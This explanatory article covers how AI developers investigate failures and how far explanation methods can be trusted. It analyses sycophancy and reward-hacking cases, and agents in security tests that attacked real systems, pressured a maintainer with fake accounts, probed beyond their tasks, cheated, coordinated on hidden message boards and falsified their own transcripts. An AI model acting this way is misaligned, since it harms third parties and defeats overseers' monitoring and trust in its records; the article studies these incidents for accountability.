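# How AI developers investigate failures, and how far explanation methods can be trusted

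## What a post-incident review is and what an explanation method claims to show

A post-incident review is an investigation that an organisation makes after something has gone wrong, to establish what happened, why, and what should change. Aviation authorities and software companies have run such reviews for decades. In 2025 and 2026 developers of artificial intelligence published a number of their own. The most detailed of these concern agents in testing, not products in use. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, with tools such as a web browser or a command line.)

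An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts in a way its developer did not intend, whether in a product, in internal use or in a test. Some official definitions are narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts only events that led to harm, while the public AI Incident Database also includes near misses. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents by late September. Detailed public reviews exist for only a handful of incidents.

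### The steps of a review

Most reviews follow the same steps: detecting the incident, containing it, preserving the records, reconstructing the events, explaining them, correcting what failed and disclosing the result.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is a fair example. In July 2026, AISI was running a cybersecurity exercise in which a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it and disclosed a week later that some agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software project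 and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

In an analysis of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Anthropic found its own cases by searching old transcripts, which record a model run's inputs, reasoning text, actions and the results returned. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real third-party systems. That scan missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August, while staff were assembling files for an outside evaluator. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

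An investigation depends on records, but logs expire. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs: activity logs, including the model's reasoning text; system documentation and change logs; and details of the tools the agent used. Rerunning the event also requires the exact model version and settings such as the random seed. According to the paper, Anthropic at that time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Sidhu and colleagues would add the organisation's own paperwork, such as approvals and documented safeguards, since the failure may lie with the organisation.

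*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an unusually strict protocol for reconstructing failures, applied to 22 failures in one agent system, all of which continued while every automated indicator stayed green. Before anyone fixes anything, the reviewer must draw the causal chain from the first event to the symptom a user saw, build a timeline (to the minute if the logs are detailed enough), and work out why the failure happened then and not earlier. The protocol divides the root cause into a trigger, an "amplifier" that spread the fault, and a "concealer" that hid it. A root cause is a condition whose removal would have prevented the incident, so there may well be several.

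The last steps do not always come in order. On 4 August AISI disclosed what had happened and worked on its security, but it did not publish its study of why the model had acted that way until 23 October (AISI, 2026). An explanation included in an early disclosure may have to be withdrawn. On 30 July Anthropic wrote that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that account, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

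### What reviewers borrow, and where AI fits it badly

ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard for investigating aircraft accidents, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, a state must protect the evidence and have an investigating authority independent of its aviation regulator. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one as soon as possible, within 12 months. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, holds up aviation as the gold standard for looking beyond the broken part, since a crash inquiry almost always studies the maintenance schedules, training protocols and communication failures that came before the crash.

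Software engineers adapted the idea. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the follow-up actions. Teams agree in advance which incidents require one, such as any loss of data. The postmortem is "blameless", meaning its writers assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. Teams avoid blame because people who fear punishment hide problems.

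That assumption makes sense for engineers, but it is awkward for an AI agent because reviewers often need to find out whether the agent did the right thing with the information it had.

Variation between runs causes more trouble. AISI ran its exercise 122 times across several models and saw unsanctioned action in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the share for Mythos 5 as nine of 43 runs. At that rate, if runs are independent, an engineer who repeated the exercise five times would have about a 31% chance of seeing no unsanctioned action, and would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a single sample is a poor guide to what caused a decision, because a reasoning model defines a distribution over many possible lines of reasoning.

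A reviewer of ordinary software can often trace a failure to a line of code or a setting that somebody wrote. A model's behaviour instead comes from training, in which developers adjust a vast set of numbers until the outputs score well, and no single number corresponds to a behaviour such as flattery. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, the company could say only that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

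The fault may also be a behavior that occurs only some of the time. In a simulated replica of one of its incidents, Anthropic found Mythos 5 willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but engineers would not normally consider a software bug fixed if it still appeared three times in ten. Sidhu and colleagues also list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

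### Four questions inside "why"

It helps to separate four questions that a review may answer:

1. What happened? Which actions did the system take, in what order, and with what effects?
2. What triggered it? Which instruction, input, permission or misconfiguration set off the behaviour on this occasion?
3. What was the model aiming at? What goal did its actions serve, and what did it take its situation to be?
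4. How did training produce the tendency? Which data, rewards or methods yielded a model that behaves this way when it meets such a trigger?

Ezell and colleagues sort causes in a similar way. Their "contextual factors" are the conditions and inputs specific to the incident. "Cognitive errors" are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, and "system factors" cover training, standing instructions and the code around the model. They use "cognitive" as an analytic label, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind. The same caution applies to describing what a model was aiming at.

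Their example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how an explanation can be incomplete. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would pass on confidential data. The public record describes the possible outcome and its trigger, but it does not establish whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. These two faults probably need different repairs.

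The role of training is the hardest question for an outsider to investigate. AISI's full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the model's statements that its targets were simulated could explain the attack. It did not assess the role of training, because that would require detailed information about the training process. Anthropic, which has that information, searched its own training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reading of evidence and found no definitive root cause.

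A review can also correctly identify a root cause without addressing the model's tendency to act dangerously. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The open connection was therefore a root cause, and closing it prevents a repeat. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that containment and monitoring do not address why a model took dangerous actions.

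### The explanation methods

To investigate why a model gave an output, reviewers use post-hoc explanations, which are accounts that the model itself or a separate method produces afterwards. Six kinds come up repeatedly.

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output, and the scores are often shown as a heat map over the words or pixels. Many versions use different formulas to measure influence against a baseline, which is a reference input such as a blank image. The method addresses the question of which part of the input triggered the output.

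Stated reasoning is the model's own account, mainly its chain of thought, which is the text it writes before it answers or acts. Reviewers read it mainly to learn what the model was trying to do, though it may also point to a trigger. Anthropic used it as the primary method in its assessment but warned that models do not always state everything that affects their actions.

Asking the model follow-up questions is another way to investigate the same matter. The investigator cuts the transcript at a chosen point, inserts a question, such as whether the systems under attack are real, and samples the model's reply. Phrasing affects the reply. Anthropic frequently got different answers to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?"

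In resampling, investigators restart the model from a point in a transcript, often with one detail edited, to see how often it acts the same way. This tests directly what triggered the behavior, and it can also test claims about the model's aims. If a model says it attacked only because the target was fake, investigators can add evidence that the target is real and count how often it still attacks. The method's weakness is that edited records and simulated replies never quite reproduce the original setting.

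Activation readings examine activations, the numbers in a model's network while it processes an input. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks those numbers into many features, few of them active at once, which people then try to name. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns the activations into a paragraph of ordinary text. Anthropic used NLAs and a simpler tool, which scores how strongly an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word, to look for differences between a model's internal state and its output. The aim is again to answer the third question. A known danger is that the text an NLA produces can contain made-up claims.

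Training-data attribution addresses the fourth question by estimating which training examples produced a behaviour. A developer can also investigate that question by experiment. For example, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and then observed its behaviour in simulated incidents.

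None of these methods is clearly the best. Reading the chain of thought and asking the model questions both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, while resampling and reading activations do not. Yet Anthropic trusts the first two most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them and because results from the other two are sensitive to how they are implemented. The argument from experience would be stronger if the methods researchers know best had been shown to be more accurate.

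### Plausible, stable, faithful

Suppose a shopper buys the same brand of tea every week and tells a friend she chooses it because it tastes better than the others. Then the shop rearranges its shelves, and she starts buying a different brand, the one now at eye level. Her explanation was sincere and plausible, and it was stable, since she would have given it in any week of the year, but it was wrong about what drove her choice.

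Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is true of the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drove the model's output. Stability is how little an explanation changes when irrelevant details change, such as the random seed or small noise in the input. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces the idea of plausibility to people like the shopper, who justify what they did with stories produced afterward.

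Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In another of their thought experiments, a heat map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better with it because the nicer-looking maps help them identify the correct answers, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's decision.

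They argue that human judgement therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Some other check is needed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the check must be able to refute the explanation, or almost any explanation will pass. Rearranging the shelves was a check of that kind, and so is resampling with an edited detail.

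Checking the stability of explanations is an easier test, but it is mostly useful for finding faults in a method. If a model gives the same output for two nearly identical inputs but the explanations differ sharply, Jacovi and Goldberg count that against the method, because they assume that similar decisions come from similar reasoning. Similar explanations are much weaker evidence in the method's favor. If a tiny change in the input does change the model's decision, a faithful explanation should change too.

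Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation method will be strictly faithful, because every explanation simplifies and so loses something. They propose grading faithfulness by degree, since a method may be faithful enough for one task or group of similar inputs but not for another. A post-incident review can meet this standard more easily than strict faithfulness, because the reviewer needs an explanation that holds for one event and its close variants, and can test it on those cases.

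## Reviews of released products that traced a failure to a known change

When a product gets worse soon after an update, its developer can undo the update and see whether the fault goes away. Several reviews from 2025 and 2026 rely mainly on this test. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each traced faults in a released product to an internal change, such as a reward used in training, a line of instructions or a piece of server code. Their evidence was records of what had changed and when, comparisons between versions, attempts to reproduce the fault, and user complaints. None of the companies reports using a standard feature attribution method or reading the model's activations, although Anthropic and xAI tested prompts line by line, which is a simple method related to feature attribution.

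### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

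By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to OpenAI. Late that night, to limit the damage, it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

To build such an update, OpenAI takes a pre-trained model and fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves. Engineers test many small adjustments separately before combining them into one candidate update.

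The April candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because people sometimes prefer to be agreed with. (Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them, which is a form of reward hacking.) OpenAI had also seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

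The candidate generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, and in the A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version while the rest keep the old one. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, and the new reward had trained the model to earn that kind of approval. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the model had become sycophantic. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test for its own models in 2022.

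Experienced staff at OpenAI also chat with each candidate model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate too eager to validate users with over-the-top language, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal test, but OpenAI's review alone makes the warning seem vaguer than it apparently was.

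That review was OpenAI's second. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared just after the rollback and explained in a few lines that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, OpenAI named the added reward, described the tests and admitted that it had overridden its own testers. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage.

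OpenAI presented its causal account as an "early assessment". It had records of what went into the update, complaints from users and a comparison of two versions, but it reported no experiment in which it retrained the model with one change left out. The rollback reversed every change at once, so it is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the failure. The claim that the thumbs ratings in particular contributed rests on reasoning about their likely effects.

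The comparison had another weakness, which OpenAI's review does not mention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were at fault, but going back further would have undone gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback could therefore show only what the April update had added, not what had already made the March version flatter people.

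### A verbal tic traced to a reward

A year later, OpenAI examined its training process much more closely to explain a far less serious fault, its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The habit became more obvious after GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which works out at roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

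OpenAI then compared answers the model had written to the same problem during training, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, and the playfulness, rather than the words, may have raised their scores. This hardly matters for finding the root cause, since training would have reinforced the words either way.

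OpenAI also had to explain why goblins appeared without the Nerdy setting. It tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with the prompt. It concluded that the habit had transferred from answers given with the prompt to answers given without it. Later training may have spread the habit further, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as training examples, and a search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

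Of the product reviews, OpenAI's goblin review goes furthest towards explaining how training produced a tendency. OpenAI reported no formal training-data attribution method. It compared reward scores and searched for words, which it could do because "goblin" is easy to search for, unlike flattery, which has no such keyword.

### Six faults in Claude

Anthropic's two product reviews deal mostly with the software around the model. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) covers bugs in the servers that run Claude. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and two related products.

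| Fault | Introduced | Undone or fixed | Reach or measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | from 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters and syntax errors in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | No share published |
| Likeliest next word sometimes dropped | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | No share published |
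| Default reasoning effort lowered | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Users who kept the default |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 3% drop on one evaluation |

An average would hide how much the routing bug's effects varied over time and between users. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers caused many more to be misrouted. The worst hour came two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some were affected much more because a conversation that had reached the wrong server was likely to keep going there. In a status notice that Willison quoted on 9 September, Anthropic had referred to "a small percentage" of requests, which was a fair description for most of August but hardly for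 the peak.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month because it could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. According to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had identified the causes and deployed mitigations for each by 12 September. Its evaluations had missed the three bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

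Two bugs in Claude show that a symptom can stop while its cause remains. Claude writes by choosing each next word, or piece of a word, from a list of probabilities. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely choice was sometimes missing from the list on Google's TPU chips, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to calculations at two levels of numerical precision, which could give different results for which word ranked highest. In August 2025, they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable words that sometimes returned completely wrong results.

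The second bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced it and sent the program to the team behind the compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. Anthropic confirmed the cause for Haiku 3.5. It only suspected the same cause for Sonnet 4, where engineers never reproduced the bug, but it undid the change there too as a precaution.

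In 2026 users again complained before Anthropic had explained the problem. Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the discontent on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic explained it.

One of the three causes took little investigation to find. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen, and the company's own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence with less reasoning.

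The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning was much harder to find. Engineers meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, to make old sessions cheaper to resume. The bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. To users, Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

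The remaining fault came from an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation) and used a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Ablation resembles feature attribution, but Anthropic measured average performance over a whole test, whereas attribution methods usually explain a single output. Anthropic did not publish the number of evaluations or the margin of error. A small drop on one test out of many could be chance, though the matching result on two models makes that less likely.

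### Grok's prompts

xAI has explained several failures of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, by pointing to changes in the instructions around the model. In May 2025 Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI's explanation was that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, bypassing code review. It did not disclose who, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* noted. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change in February as well, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. After the May incident xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts.

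In July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. This time xAI gave a fuller account, which *Groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to the code that prepares Grok's input began adding outdated instructions. xAI switched the bot off some 16 hours later. It then ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and blamed three lines, in a passage that Willison quotes. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI deleted the added instructions and replayed the conversations that had set off the worst posts to confirm that the problem had gone.

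xAI's test is better designed than OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o because it tests single lines and uses the real conversations that triggered the failure. But xAI published no results, so readers cannot tell how many conversations it replayed, how often Grok misbehaved with each line present, or whether any one line was enough by itself to cause the misbehavior.

Another possible cause was an earlier change to Grok's public instructions. Over the 4 July weekend, days before the update that xAI blamed, the company changed them to tell Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). xAI did not discuss that change in its statement. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanation "easily falsified" in a TechCrunch article excerpted in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* (Business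 & Human Rights Resource Centre).

One exchange fits xAI's explanation poorly. xAI wrote that the instructions made Grok reinforce views already present in a thread. The TIME article *Elon Musk's AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok's 'Horrific' Antisemitic Posts* describes a case in which an account with a Jewish surname had apparently insulted children killed in a flood, and a user asked which historical figure would best deal with such posts. Grok named Hitler, then made antisemitic remarks about the surname. TIME quotes no earlier antisemitic post that Grok could have echoed.

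Publishing the prompts made some outside checks possible. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. But a published prompt is only useful for this if the model receives no other instructions, and according to xAI, the July failure came from instructions that other code had added.

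### How much a rollback proves

Undoing a change tests whether it caused the fault. If the fault continues, the developer probably suspected the wrong thing. The developer can run this test on the product itself instead of a simulated copy. The evidence is stronger if the fault returns when engineers restore the change, which they can do safely in a test environment.

In practice, comparing behavior before and after a rollback is seldom so simple. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt only hours before it began the rollback, so any drop in complaints that Monday could have come from either step. A rare fault can also seem to have gone when nothing has changed. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, an engineer who sent 100 independent requests would have had about a 45% chance of seeing no misrouted requests.

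The method also requires investigators to suspect a particular change. In October 2025 the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated complaints that it was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that engineers ran evaluations on every version of the program from 0.40 onwards, compared the exact input reaching the model across months of releases, and removed over 60 optional settings to narrow the search. They found several small faults, including a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence and affected under 0.25% of sessions, but no large one that would explain a steady decline. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside developer, johnzfitch, maintains that the team missed a fault in version 0.43, released on 1 October. The developer reported it in January 2026 with benchmarks and a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI then fixed it. If that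 account is right, the team had tested the faulty version, but the tests did not measure what had gone wrong.

Even a perfect rollback identifies only what triggered a failure, not how the trigger acted inside the model. That leaves little unexplained for Anthropic's server bugs, because the fault was in code that engineers can read, but much more for Grok. xAI wrote that the added lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" to be engaging, and also that they made it prioritize the tone of earlier posts. Deleting the lines would stop the offensive posts in either case, so engineers cannot tell from the rollback which of these happened, or whether both did.

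Removing a trigger also does not remove what the model has learned. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5, whose training began before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had that personality.

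## How investigators reconstructed the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had to work backwards from records of what the agents had done and written, because it had no single recent update to undo, unlike when GPT-4o began flattering people. It published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

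At first neither company knew they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether it had affected any OpenAI data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on their own research network, which they had no reason to connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

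### A search through past training

To find out why the agents behaved as they did, OpenAI examined the training of the models involved. It searched the chains of thought, actions and final outputs of millions of past runs for the kinds of behaviour the incident had revealed. It then measured how often some of these behaviours occurred over the course of a training run that contributed to the main model, an internal research model trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents.

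Over the part of training that OpenAI examined, agents increasingly explored or exploited parts of their computing environment outside their task (out-of-bounds probing). The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. Cheating also increased, though most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

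A rising rate does not by itself show that training taught the behaviour, since the model was also becoming more capable. OpenAI's individual examples help because they show what training rewarded. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site that had no control for setting the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrative rights over the machine, used them to change the time, and received a positive reward. Another agent had to recreate a program that it could test only from outside. It found a way to read the hidden original, copied it, and was also rewarded.

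OpenAI does not describe retraining the model without such examples, so it cannot say how much of the July behaviour they account for. It also ran the search already knowing which behaviour to look for. That is a good way to measure how the behaviour spread, but it could easily miss a contributing cause that looks different. OpenAI gives no error rate for the search, and nobody could check millions of runs by hand.

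After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during the same security exercise. In preliminary runs, using the system prompt and surrounding software that customers receive could cut the rate of attacks to less than a hundredth of the rate under the sparser prompts that OpenAI uses for research models. The behaviour evidently depends heavily on the setting, but because the prompt and software changed together, the runs don't show which of them made the difference.

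### The tasks nobody had solved

The security test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. According to OpenAI, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, 93% came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

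OpenAI believes the difficult tasks were a significant factor in leading agents to probe their surroundings. METR similarly explains that an agent with no legitimate solution searches widely for an illegitimate one. But agents also work longer when a task remains unsolved, and OpenAI found separately that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the message board. Some of the 47-fold difference may therefore reflect longer runs. Comparing agents with solved and unsolved tasks after equal amounts of work would help, but OpenAI published no such comparison.

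The number of impossible tasks is also uncertain. Some of the 198 may just be very hard. But METR cites an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, well above 22%. If that estimate is right, models probably obtained correct flags for some impossible tasks by other routes, and the 198 does not include those tasks.

### Warnings that staff saw

OpenAI learned much of what it now knows about the months before July by reviewing old logs, but its staff saw some warnings at the time. Around 26 May an internal team noticed that an agent was using a message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI does not describe any action that followed. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal software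 store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

Heavy traffic from the agents then knocked the software store offline late on 4 July. This time responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the store down, revoked the agents' credentials and launched a rebuilt version with tighter restrictions. Security evaluations resumed on 7 July, and four days later agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

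OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware at that time of the message board or of the significance of agents communicating with one another. But responders had identified the board on or soon after 27 June, so the company had the information and evidently failed to pass it to the leaders who needed to know.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It has since promised clearer rules for escalating such cases, and says it is still reviewing how it handles them. Its report does not explain why the on-call staff thought the June run could safely continue. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from its models and none from its employees. The employees' reasoning matters most here,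 because without it readers cannot tell whether the on-call staff misjudged the danger or had no rule requiring them to stop the run.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigators could not fill this gap because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, all with the original chains of thought.

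The agreement set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators were not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by the Redwood researcher on the team, adds that OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. Almost all the data came from 7–13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems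 after 13 July.

The team also could not run the main model, which powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out resampling, so the investigators could not test whether the model would still have joined the attack if its task had been solvable. METR therefore based its explanation of the agents' behavior on what they did and wrote at the time.

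OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to the company contained over 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers know what OpenAI was allowed to redact, but they have to trust METR's statement about what it removed.

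### Checking the records

The team started with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 by the end of its first visit. OpenAI had selected all of them by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, the investigators tested how much this selection covered. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, identified 15 that concerned the attack, and tried to find the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30%.

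For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the earlier ones. It had chosen them with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board. METR learned only then that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. It would have missed this if the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned.

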